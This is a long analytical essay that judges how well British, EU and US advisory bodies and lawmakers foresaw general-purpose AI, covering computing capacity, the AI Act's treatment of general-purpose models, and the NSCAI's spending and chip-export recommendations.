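Hall and Pesenti proposed data trusts because they thought AI developers lacked access to data. They wanted a standard set of terms, rather than a new kind of institution, so that a hospital and a company, for example, could share data without negotiating everything from the beginning. The Open Data Institute tried the idea on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data from Greenwich. The problem was real, and it still exists for medical records. But the developers of general-purpose models got most of their training data from the public web without asking anyone, so the largest later advances did not depend on such agreements.

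### The missing computers

In his statement for the UK government, Pesenti reduced the review to "three fundamentals": access to data, a supply of skills and the promotion of AI. Computing power was not among them, and the review's proposal on it was modest. It recommended that public research bodies jointly work out how much capacity researchers needed and bargain for it.

JASON had warned nine months earlier that only organisations with large data sets and many GPUs could do cutting-edge research. British advisers had access to the same facts but were less worried. The House of Lords committee named growing computing power as one of three causes of AI's recent progress, alongside data and better algorithms, but wrote that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft now let customers use huge amounts of it "with relative ease". If that was so, a country had little need to own the computers itself.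 This held for the experiments most researchers ran in 2017, but not for leading models once a single training run needed thousands of the best chips for months.

The government asked for a proper assessment of computing capacity only later. Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher who had briefed the Lords in Cambridge in 2017, led the independent review. It reported in March 2023 that Britain had 1.3% of the world's capacity in 2022 and none of the 25 most powerful computers. It recommended that the government quickly acquire about 3,000 top-grade AI chips for researchers, who then had fewer than 1,000 between them.

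In December 2019 Pesenti, by then head of AI at Facebook, told Wired that the cost of the biggest experiments was rising tenfold each year and was already in seven figures. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that", so the field would reach a limit. Costs soon reached nine figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

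Pesenti's mistake helps explain what the 2017 review left out, since someone who thinks very large experiments will soon become unaffordable has little reason to tell a government to prepare for them. He was right that costs could not keep multiplying by ten every year, but he underestimated how much investors would pay for models that kept getting better. By 2019 he was working for one of the few companies rich enough to run such experiments.

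### Reading the silence on general AI

Hall and Pesenti's silence on general AI should not be read as a policy judgment that it was too remote to discuss. Their task was to help an industry grow, not to look at long-run capabilities or risks. They must have known that others were discussing general AI, because DeepMind, the best-known AI company in Britain, was openly trying to build a general learning system. Reviewers could have made the same 18 recommendations, including the call for more PhD students, whether they expected general AI in 2030 or in 2130.

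A small calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose that, before reading the review, we think it equally likely that its authors expected general AI within 20 years or much later. Suppose also that, given this task, 80% of reviewers who expected it soon would leave it out of their recommendations, and 95% of those who expected it late would do the same. The probability that these authors expected it late is then

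0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The silence raises our estimate from 50% to 54%. These percentages are invented, but other plausible ones give a similarly small shift, because neither group had much reason to raise the subject, given the task.

Pesenti's later statements are much better evidence. In the Wired interview he said that AI was very far from human intelligence and lacked common sense. In May 2020 he wrote on Twitter that there was "no such thing as AGI" and that researchers were nowhere near matching human intelligence. He was replying to Elon Musk's public claims, and tweets are not careful forecasts. Still, he is very unlikely to have expected general AI soon in 2017 and then changed his mind by 2020, since systems had improved so much in between. We can't infer Hall's views from his remarks.

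His May 2020 assessment of AI was defensible on a strict definition of general AI, but the timing was unlucky because OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper two weeks later.

### Why the Lords chose narrow AI

The Lords committee had a much broader task than Hall and Pesenti. The House appointed it in June 2017 to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence", which plainly include those of general AI. Chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, the committee gathered 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses, and its members took a lesson in programming a neural network. Given that broad task and the evidence it gathered, the committee was making a judgment about general AI when it put the subject aside.

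The committee defined general AI as a machine that can think, or convincingly simulate, "all of the intellectual capacities of a human being". It said that "AI" in its report would mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise, because narrow systems had made great progress and would probably affect people's lives most, while there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI.

For the last claim, the committee cited only written evidence, in a footnote, from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford. He was well qualified, and many of his colleagues would have agreed with him, but one person's evidence is thin support for a judgment that determined the scope of a report of more than 180 pages.

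As a description of 2018, "little" was fair but "no" went too far. In December 2017, while the committee was still hearing witnesses, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that used a single method to teach itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind had to train it separately for each game, so every trained version was narrow, but the method was more general than those behind earlier game-playing programs, which had depended on human knowledge of one game. The transformer, on which today's general-purpose models rely, had appeared in June 2017. Almost nobody then recognised it as a step towards general AI, so it would be unreasonable to blame the Lords for missing it.

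The prediction that narrow systems would have the greatest impact is too vague to score, because it has no date and general-purpose models don't fit either of the committee's categories. It seemed much more likely to be right in 2018 than it does now. The fraud detectors and film recommendations that the committee described are still widely used, but since 2023 most new uses of AI, and most arguments about it, have involved general-purpose models.

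### What the committee heard at DeepMind, and from whom it took advice

Eight members of the committee visited DeepMind in September 2017 and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to the committee's note of the meeting, one of the company's aims was to develop "the world's first general purpose learning machine that can adapt to any task". Its staff demonstrated a program learning the arcade game Breakout. They told the visitors that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully understand what future systems would be able to do.

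This is consistent with the committee's view that general AI had made little progress, since a company can pursue an aim without being near it. But it was a good reason to examine the question at more length. If the country's leading AI company is trying to build a general system and says nobody knows what such systems could do, the natural conclusion is uncertainty. The committee sounded more confident in its summary, where it found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and judged the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane", though still pressing.

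Many witnesses encouraged this view. AI researchers and others connected with the industry complained that films and newspapers had given the public an unduly negative picture of AI. Some said talk of superintelligence drew attention to remote threats and away from immediate ones. Several also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and DeepMind worried about premature regulation. People with such worries have an incentive to call alarming possibilities remote, though that doesn't make them wrong. The two witnesses the committee cited on this point, the academics John Naughton and Toby Walsh, were not speaking for companies.

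There were also incentives to exaggerate AI's potential. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič told the committee that scientists did so to win research grants. Christopher Bishop, who ran Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, thought AI was overhyped but also that software development was undergoing a transformation. The committee, which had Mateja Jamnik as a specialist adviser throughout the inquiry, came to mostly cautious conclusions.

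### The committee's record on near-term AI

The House of Lords committee was better at describing the near future. Its report opens with an imaginary day in which a video appears to show an MP attacking her party leader, and experts argue over whether it is genuine. Later, a fake email imitates a partner's writing style, and "Sarah" on the bank's telephone line sounds like a person but turns out to be software. The committee said that every sentence described something already in use or about to become available.

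All of this has come true, and fraudsters now commonly use faked videos and cloned voices. "Imminently" was optimistic for Sarah, because the bank chatbots of 2018 could handle only basic queries. Convincing open-ended conversation came several years later, from general-purpose models. The committee foresaw some of the most important effects of those models but expected narrow systems to produce them.

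The report was also right to expect that interest and investment would last longer than in earlier booms, because companies were already using AI in commercial products. Its prediction that the excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely is too vague to score. Its history of British policy, commissioned from a doctoral student, called Lighthill's assessments "arguably prescient" and noted that many in the field still did not consider a general-purpose system a feasible goal. Within a few years, general-purpose models contradicted Lighthill's account of how programs succeed.

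The committee wanted Britain to look beyond deep learning and invest in less researched areas of AI. Prowler.io, a Cambridge start-up, had told the committee, fairly, that deep learning needed far more data than people do and that its decisions were usually impenetrable. Funding neglected ideas is a sensible use of public money, but it would not have prepared Britain for the most general systems, which came from deep learning on a much larger scale.

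The committee recommended that the government convene a global summit on norms for AI, and in November 2023 the government held one at Bletchley Park. Its main subject was the danger from the most capable general-purpose models, which was much closer to the fears the committee had set aside than to the mundane risks it had raised.

### The National AI Strategy of 2021

By then the government's own position had changed. The *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan published in September 2021, was still mostly about growth, skills and investment. But the government wrote in the governance section that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes that such a system would bring. A non-aligned system pursues goals that its makers and users do not want.

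The officials conceded that general AI might seem like science fiction, but said that concern about it was not limited to the fringes of the field. They gave priority to the economic and social effects of nearer-term systems, and expected that long before general AI existed, AI would change the world as much as the car or the internet had. They also promised to monitor progress more precisely, to assess long-term safety risks across government, and to consider more general AI as a top-level security issue.

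This is a policy judgment rather than a forecast. The government gave no date or probability, and one can take a risk seriously while thinking it unlikely in one's lifetime. Three years earlier, the Lords had treated general AI as a distraction from the real issues, but the government now considered it worth watching alongside them.

Part of the apparent change comes from comparing different bodies. Hall and Pesenti were independent advisers, and the Lords committee belonged to Parliament, so neither spoke for ministers. The fairest comparison is with the government's own Industrial Strategy of November 2017, which responded to the Hall–Pesenti review. The strategy made AI one of four "Grand Challenges" and aimed to put Britain at the forefront of the technology. By its 2021 plan, the government had added concern about general AI while keeping its ambition for growth.

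It is hard to know what caused this. GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, and late that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any earlier program. Officials writing a ten-year plan also had more reason to think about distant risks than those writing a plan for an industry. Hall and Pesenti had an indirect part in it, since they had recommended the AI Council, which included Hall and called for a national strategy in January 2021.

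The government's position in 2021 has aged better than the Lords' position of 2018, mainly because it did not depend on general AI being far away. It was weaker on practical measures. Unlike the White House officials of 2016, the government listed no milestones that would show more general AI was approaching. When OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months later, Britain still had no public body whose job was to test such a model.

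## The European Union's expert group of 2018–2019 and the first draft of the AI Act

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Union was already negotiating a law on AI, but the first draft had no category for such a model. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had written that draft after taking advice from a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The Commission set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The Commission later described the group's work as "central" to its approach to AI.

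### What the experts meant by general AI

AI HLEG's *A Definition of AI* (2018) describes general AI as a system that can perform "most activities that humans can do", and narrow AI as one that can perform "one or few specific tasks". Its standard for general AI is lower than the White House's "full range of cognitive tasks" in that a system could fail at many things and still manage most, but higher in that human activities include physical work such as cooking, nursing and laying bricks.

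The group classed every AI system then in use as narrow. That was a fair description of December 2018.

The group also named three capabilities that researchers still had to build to achieve general AI: common sense reasoning, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose. All three were open problems in 2018, but only common sense clearly follows from the group's definition of general AI. Like JASON, the group confused the ability to do what people do with the ability to choose one's own goals. General-purpose models now handle many everyday questions that need common sense, though not reliably. Whether general AI needs the other two capabilities is still open.

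### How the "very distant future" disappeared

The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (AI HLEG, 2018) on the same day as the definition. A short passage on longer-term concerns gave three examples: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The experts wrote that these developments still seemed to belong to "the very distant future", and that their probability might be "very low" and their harm "very high". In a footnote on self-improvement, they warned that a general AI that designed its own more powerful successor might lose alignment with human values, even if its makers had built those values in carefully.

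The expert group advised keeping long-term risks in view and spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them. This makes sense if a small chance of a very large harm can matter as much as a large chance of a small one. For example, a 1% chance of losing €1 billion and a 50% chance of losing €20 million both have an expected loss of €10 million. However, the group also called some long-term risks "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that no one can calculate their probability scientifically. If general AI was one of these, the group had no good basis for calling its probability very low.

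The members had not agreed on any of this and said so in a warning above the passage. More than 500 people commented on the draft, and they were just as divided. Nathalie Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the risks of general AI and of artificial moral agents caused more argument than any other subject. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, says members were still debating them in the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether general AI was one. Members of the same interest group often disagreed with each other, so this was not a dispute between industry and its critics.

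The final guidelines of April 2019 moved general AI from the main text to a footnote, where the group wrote that some people saw it as a long-term concern, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". The group dropped its estimate of a very low probability and the phrase about the very distant future. It also replaced its advice to invest in reducing the uncertainty with a call for regular assessments.

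The rules required the group to seek consensus, and all 52 members signed. They reached agreement by removing the judgment about timing. "Very distant" was too vague to score, but it indicated what some of the experts thought. The final text records only that people disagreed. That was accurate, and more honest than the consensus the White House officials had claimed in 2016, but it gave legislators little to plan with.

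In both versions, the group wrote that AI was still "domain-specific". That sentence hardly changed between them, and it aged faster than the rest. In February 2019, between the two versions, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. It did most of these badly, so the experts were still right about the AI that people could use. But it was an early sign that one model might serve many purposes.

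### Sorting AI by what it is for

In June 2019 the group recommended that the EU consider binding rules for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including duties to keep records and undergo checks before use. The European Commission proposed such rules on 21 April 2021 in *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*. The proposal would ban certain practices, set "specific requirements for high-risk AI systems", and impose transparency rules on systems such as those that talk to people. Other AI systems would face no new duties.

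The rules for a system depended mostly on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company or person that develops a system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An annex listed eight areas in which certain purposes counted as high-risk, including education, employment, policing and border control. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it worked, make sure people could oversee it, and show that it met these requirements before selling it.

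European law already regulated many products according to their stated purpose. The checks on a medical device, for example, depend on what its manufacturer says it is for. The Commission could therefore have chosen this approach without any view on general AI, and it is hard to say how much the expert group's judgment influenced the choice. But the approach works only if each system has a defined purpose, which fits the group's description of current systems as receiving their goals from a human being. The Commission's legal definition of AI similarly referred to "human-defined objectives".

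Suppose a developer sells two companies access to a language model. The first company sends the model incoming emails and asks it to decide whether each one is spam. The second sends it job applications and asks it to pick candidates for interview. Both use the same model, with the same weights, and only the text they send is different.

The 2021 proposal would have placed no new obligations on the spam filter; the Commission used spam filters as an example of AI with minimal risk. Screening job applicants was on the high-risk list, so the second company would have had to meet the full set of requirements. It could do some of the work itself, such as testing for bias. It might run 1,000 applications through the model twice, changing only the names, and discover a serious bias because the model chose 300 applicants when they had men's names and 240 when they had women's. But the company could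 not look for the cause in the training data, because only the developer has them. The developer, which had sold a model with no stated purpose, would have had no clear duty to help.

Making the developer responsible for every high-risk use has the opposite problem. The developer would have to prepare for recruitment, school exams, asylum claims and everything else on the list, including uses it knew nothing about. Customers who only wanted a spam filter would help pay for this preparation.

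The proposal also left a gap by making customers who changed a system's purpose responsible as providers only if the system was already high-risk. The rule did not cover an employer who turned an ordinary, low-risk chatbot into a high-risk system by pasting job applications into it.

### Three years of repairs

The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament both had to agree on the law. The Council began revising the proposal within months. Slovenia, which then chaired its meetings, circulated the first full set of changes on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT was released. These changes appear in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

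| Date | Text | What the developer of a general-purpose model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Nothing specific; duties followed from intended purpose |
| November 2021 | Slovenian compromise | Nothing, unless the developer itself gave the system a regulated purpose |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Meet adapted high-risk requirements if the system might have high-risk uses, unless the developer had ruled out all such uses in good faith |
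| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check data sources and register the model, whatever its use |
| June 2024 | Final Act | Document the model and inform customers; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is among the most powerful |

Slovenia's version recognised that some systems had no single purpose, but placed the whole burden on whoever gave them one. In the example, the recruitment company would still have had to answer for training data it had never seen. The Council's position a year later moved some of the burden back to developers. BSA, a software industry trade association, argued in a September 2022 statement that including general-purpose AI would "directly counter the main objective" of the Act, which was to regulate well-defined risky uses. Its members had an obvious interest in the outcome, but BSA described the Commission's proposal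 fairly.

Parliament went further and wrote duties for the models themselves. It called them foundation models, a term Stanford researchers had introduced in August 2021. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it on 21 May (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

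The final Act keeps the high-risk list and adds a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their developers must write technical documentation, tell the companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The legal definition of AI no longer requires that people define a system's objectives.

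The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means risk from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 6*ND* rule of thumb shows where that line falls. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

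6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold. GPT-3, the best-known general-purpose model when the Commission made its proposal, used about 3% of the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

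Training computation is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and a finished model can often do better if it spends longer on each problem. The Commission can change the threshold later or add a model that falls below it to the group.

In the recruitment example, the company that builds the screening tool is still the provider of a high-risk system, but the model's developer now has to give that company information about the model. The employer with the chatbot is covered too, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk now counts as its provider. This closes the gap, though a small firm could take on a provider's duties without realising it.

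The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether officials failed to see it coming

Commission officials could have seen the difficulty without predicting general AI, by asking what the intended purpose of GPT-3 was. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May 2020 and started offering it to businesses in June, ten months before the proposal. Customers were soon using this one model to write advertisements, answer questions and produce simple programs.

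The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), issued with the proposal, calls AI an "emerging general-purpose technology". This is weak evidence that the Commission foresaw general AI, because economists use that phrase for technologies, such as electricity, that spread through many industries. AI could spread that way even if each system did only one job.

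The Commission had expected AI to change, and it proposed to review the high-risk list every year. But it could add new uses only within the eight areas already on the list, and it had no equivalent way to deal with a system that had no specific purpose.

Still, it was reasonable to regulate AI by its intended purpose. A biased model does far more damage screening job applicants than filtering junk mail, whether it is general-purpose or narrow. The final Act still treats recruitment as high-risk for this reason. In 2021 there was also no accepted way to tell which general models were dangerous, so early rules for them might have burdened small developers for little benefit.

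Lawmakers corrected the design before the Act became law, but in other respects they were late. The Council had noticed the problem well before ChatGPT made it famous, but its first response was to exempt developers, and lawmakers took another two years to agree on binding duties for them. The slow pace of EU lawmaking gave them time to do this. If the institutions had approved the Commission's text quickly, the gap would have become law just as general-purpose models came into wide use. Even so, the Commission could not fine the developer of such a model until almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

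The Commission chose a reasonable way to regulate uses of AI, but it did not foresee that a single model would have so many uses. The expert group's judgment of the state of general AI was correct for 2018, but by 2021 officials needed a new assessment. The group's call for regular assessments could have prompted one.

Some of the concerns that divided the experts returned in the final Act. Its preamble mentions problems controlling models that do not follow human intent, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. Training other models is close to the self-improvement that the group had described in its draft footnote and left out of the final guidelines. Legislators could include it without settling when general AI will arrive, the question on which the experts had been stuck, because the duty to assess such risks depends on what a model can do.

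## The 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body, told Congress in its final report that the United States was moving far too slowly on AI. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) says the commission submitted the report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote. This was seven weeks before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The report is 756 pages long, and none of its sixteen chapters is about general AI.

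Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, they described the 15 members as technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academic leaders. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* names four from large technology companies: Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. Other members included Steve Chien, who worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA, and Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before running the intelligence agencies' research arm.

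Congress created the commission in the defence policy act for 2019 and asked it how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. One of the act's five definitions of AI was a system "designed to think or act like a human", so the commission's remit included general AI. Matheny, at least, also knew that serious researchers were discussing it. The commission gave general AI little space, which can fairly be read as a policy judgment, unlike Hall and Pesenti's silence.

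The commission worked for two years. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari recalls classified and unclassified briefings, staff on loan from government agencies, and meetings with hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society. He found that nearly all of these people agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that investment in it was urgent, and that democratic principles should guide its use, but he does not list any agreement about how soon general AI might arrive.

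### Two hundred words on general AI

The commission's main statement on general AI is one paragraph in its technical chapter. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the paragraph is about 200 words long and would fill less than half of one of the 756 pages. The final version of the chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and the opening sentence, in which the commissioners credited AI so far with "narrow and deep competencies".

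In the draft, the commissioners wrote that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but they judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still thought the United States should study general AI and work towards it, which was stronger support than JASON's recommendation of "modest" spending.

The commission offered no evidence for "decades". The paragraph's only footnote cites two web articles listing companies that were trying to build general AI, one titled "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI". White House officials in 2016 had at least reported how widely experts disagreed about the date. The commission's certainty is also odd because two pages earlier it had written that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult" and that few people five years before would have predicted the recent advances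 in language.

Whether the forecast has already failed depends on what the commission meant by general AI. It described AGI as the goal of taking AI "beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". GPT-4 arguably did that in March 2023, which would make the forecast wrong by this loose standard. But in the same paragraph the commission noted that people, unlike machines at the time, learn without labelled examples, carry skills over from one task to another, and reason with a large stock of common sense. It most likely meant a machine that could do all this about as well as a person. If so, the forecast has not failed, but no one can confirm it before 2041.

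### What the commission made of GPT-3

The commission reported less than a year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. In the technical chapter, it described systems that could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose" and cited the GPT-3 paper. The draft also mentions a developer who used GPT-3 to build an app that makes websites from a spoken or written description. Officials who read this in 2021 had good reason to expect that computers would soon write essays and software.

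But the commission treated GPT-3 as a very good writing machine. A table in the draft sorts current uses of AI into six areas and lists GPT-3 as an example under language. Software that watches cattle for signs of illness is listed under another area. Nothing in the table suggests that one model might eventually work in several of these areas.

In a footnote on the limits of machine learning, the commission wrote that systems "are trained to solve narrow tasks" and need large amounts of labelled data. Two footnotes later it cited the GPT-3 paper, which described an exception to both claims. The first footnote fairly summarised the AI most organisations used in 2021, when OpenAI still restricted access to GPT-3, but it was already out of date as a description of the most advanced systems.

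The commission also expected the next decade of research to focus on building existing knowledge into AI, finding new ways to learn, and making systems more reliable. Its examples included systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, methods that need less data, and "generalized structured ontologies" (organised catalogues of concepts and the relations between them). For the last of these, it cited Cyc, a project whose staff have been writing down common-sense facts by hand since 1984.

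That decade runs to 2031, but halfway through it the forecast looks poor on methods, because models acquired much of their everyday knowledge in training rather than from catalogues. The commission did better on synthetic data, or computer-generated training examples, which it named as a promising approach and which developers now use heavily. It also foresaw teams of cooperating software agents, which companies now run. It saw "no AI slowdown in sight", and there has been none.

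### The dated claims and targets

Most of the dates in the commission's report are targets for what should happen, so the question is whether the government met them.

| Claim or target | Kind | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China "could surpass" the United States in AI within a decade | Dated forecast | Too vague to score |
| The US military will lose its technical superiority if trends don't change | Conditional forecast | Too vague to score |
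| Defence and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | Target | Probably missed, though the definition has no threshold |
| $8 billion a year for Pentagon AI research by 2025 | Target | Missed |
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Target | Missed |
| Many intelligence tasks automated by 2030 | Target | Still open |

In the draft, the commission wrote that China could become the world's AI superpower within ten years, and cited a 2019 index of countries' AI capacity. The word "could" is consistent with a 5% chance or a 60% chance. The commission also didn't define an AI superpower, though one country might lead in research papers and industrial robots while another had the best models and chips.

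The evidence on the American lead is mixed so far. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming and showed that the lead could be a matter of months. As of late 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra, an American model, has the best results on the hardest mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, and China still can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers.

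NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* quotes senior officers who warned that the United States would lose its military superiority "in the coming years" if current trends continued. Those trends changed, at least in AI spending and chip controls, so a lasting American lead would not prove the officers wrong.

The commission wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and it defined the term in almost the same words for both. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, it meant that soldiers would have basic digital skills and access to the computers and software needed for "ubiquitous AI integration". In NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, it meant that intelligence staff would have the same skills and tools at every stage of their work.

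The intelligence agencies were not close to this in 2024. That year the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, published *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* with an Australian institute. According to the report, managers had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to tasks such as summarising documents, for reasons that included technical faults, unclear rules and doubts that the software could add much to the work of expert analysts. SCSP campaigns for faster adoption, so it had an interest in describing the agencies as slow, but it also called the managers' technical and legal worries well founded.

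The Pentagon caught up on access just before the deadline, in December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to about three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. But giving staff access to chatbots does not put AI into every exercise and operation, and the department is still working on the framework it needs to assess its models. It therefore probably missed the target, although "baseline digital literacy" and "ubiquitous" are vague enough for an official to argue otherwise.

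The commission wanted to raise the Pentagon's AI research budget from about $1.5 billion in 2021 to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). For 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $1.8 billion for AI. For 2026, it requested over $13 billion for AI and autonomous systems together, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

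The commission wanted annual non-defence spending on AI to reach $32 billion by 2026, as Defense One (2021) reported. It proposed doubling the budget every year from $2 billion in 2022, a pace at which any agency would have found it hard to spend the money well. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to reach $32 billion, when actual spending was roughly a tenth of that.

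**Intelligence work by 2030.** In its chapter on intelligence, the commission asked agencies to start immediately on automating each stage of their work "to the greatest extent possible", and to run all available information through AI before an analyst saw it. The stages would eventually form one continuous pipeline. The 2030 date in the heading comes from VentureBeat's account.

Models can now translate, summarise and sort documents well, so much of this is technically possible. A pipeline is more demanding than its parts, because errors build up. Intelligence work has six stages in the commission's account, from deciding what to look for to distributing the results. If a system handles each stage correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct in only

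0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

of cases. Raising that to 95% would require each stage to be right more than 99% of the time. The commission wanted people to work alongside the machines, which would catch some errors, but an analyst can't easily notice a document that the software wrongly discarded at an early stage.

### Who would pay for the computers

The commission understood better than Hall and Pesenti that computing power mattered. It called chips the hardware "on which all AI runs" and warned that the cost of computing and data was shutting universities and small companies out of the most advanced research. It proposed a national resource to give researchers access to computers and data, and the government started a pilot in January 2024.

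The commission also expected AI to spread well beyond large states and companies, because many of the tools were free and cloud computing was cheap. Both expectations have held up. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but anyone can download a fairly good one.

The commission was wrong about where the money for AI would come from. In the draft, it wrote that even large technology companies could not be expected to match China's resources or "make the big investments the U.S. will need to stay ahead". According to VentureBeat, the commission called $40 billion of federal money a "modest down payment" and imagined hundreds of billions more in later years. In 2025 alone, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent several hundred billion dollars on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. The government didn't have to pay for this, because investors came to believe that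 general-purpose models would be worth far more than the uses of AI the commission had described.

### The advice on chipmaking machines

The commission's advice on chip factories has aged best. Factories print circuits on silicon with light, in a process called lithography. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in a single exposure is roughly

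*R* = *k* × λ / *NA*

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* is a factor that cannot go below 0.25. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, so *R* can't be smaller than about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an *NA* of 0.33, which brings the limit down to about 10.

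NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse to let China buy EUV or immersion lithography machines. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the first Trump administration had already worked with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China. Refusing immersion machines as well would have gone much further, because factories around the world use them for ordinary chips.

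Governments followed only part of this advice. They kept blocking exports of EUV machines to China and later restricted the better immersion models, but China had already bought many of these and could still get others. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers had continued to supply China with "vast quantities" of highly capable equipment that fell outside the definition of advanced.

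The commission was right to name immersion machines in 2021. Chinese factories use them to get around the 36-nanometre limit by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the others almost perfectly. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that this makes the 5-nanometre process of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, 40 to 50% more expensive than that of Taiwan's TSMC. As few as 20% of the chips work. Even so, SMIC makes small numbers of nearly state-of-the-art chips without EUV machines, and AEI, a conservative think tank, wants the loophole closed.

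The report was also right to insist that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan act together. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States acted first, in October 2022, and reached an agreement with both governments in early 2023.

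Congress adopted much of the commission's advice on building chip factories in the United States. The commission wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, to have several domestic sources of the best ones, and to offer manufacturers a 40% tax credit. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided a 25% credit and about $39 billion in subsidies for factories, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. SCSP credits $400 billion of private investment with making the domestic supply more secure. TSMC started mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, two generations after its 5-nanometre process, so the lead the commission wanted exists, but it depends heavily on factories in Taiwan.

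### Controlling AI chips by their use

The commission recommended much milder controls on AI chips themselves. It proposed "targeted end-use export controls" to stop buyers from using American chips to violate human rights. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs was the obvious example. Sellers would have had to find out what customers planned to do with the chips, but a Chinese company with an acceptable purpose could have kept buying the best ones available.

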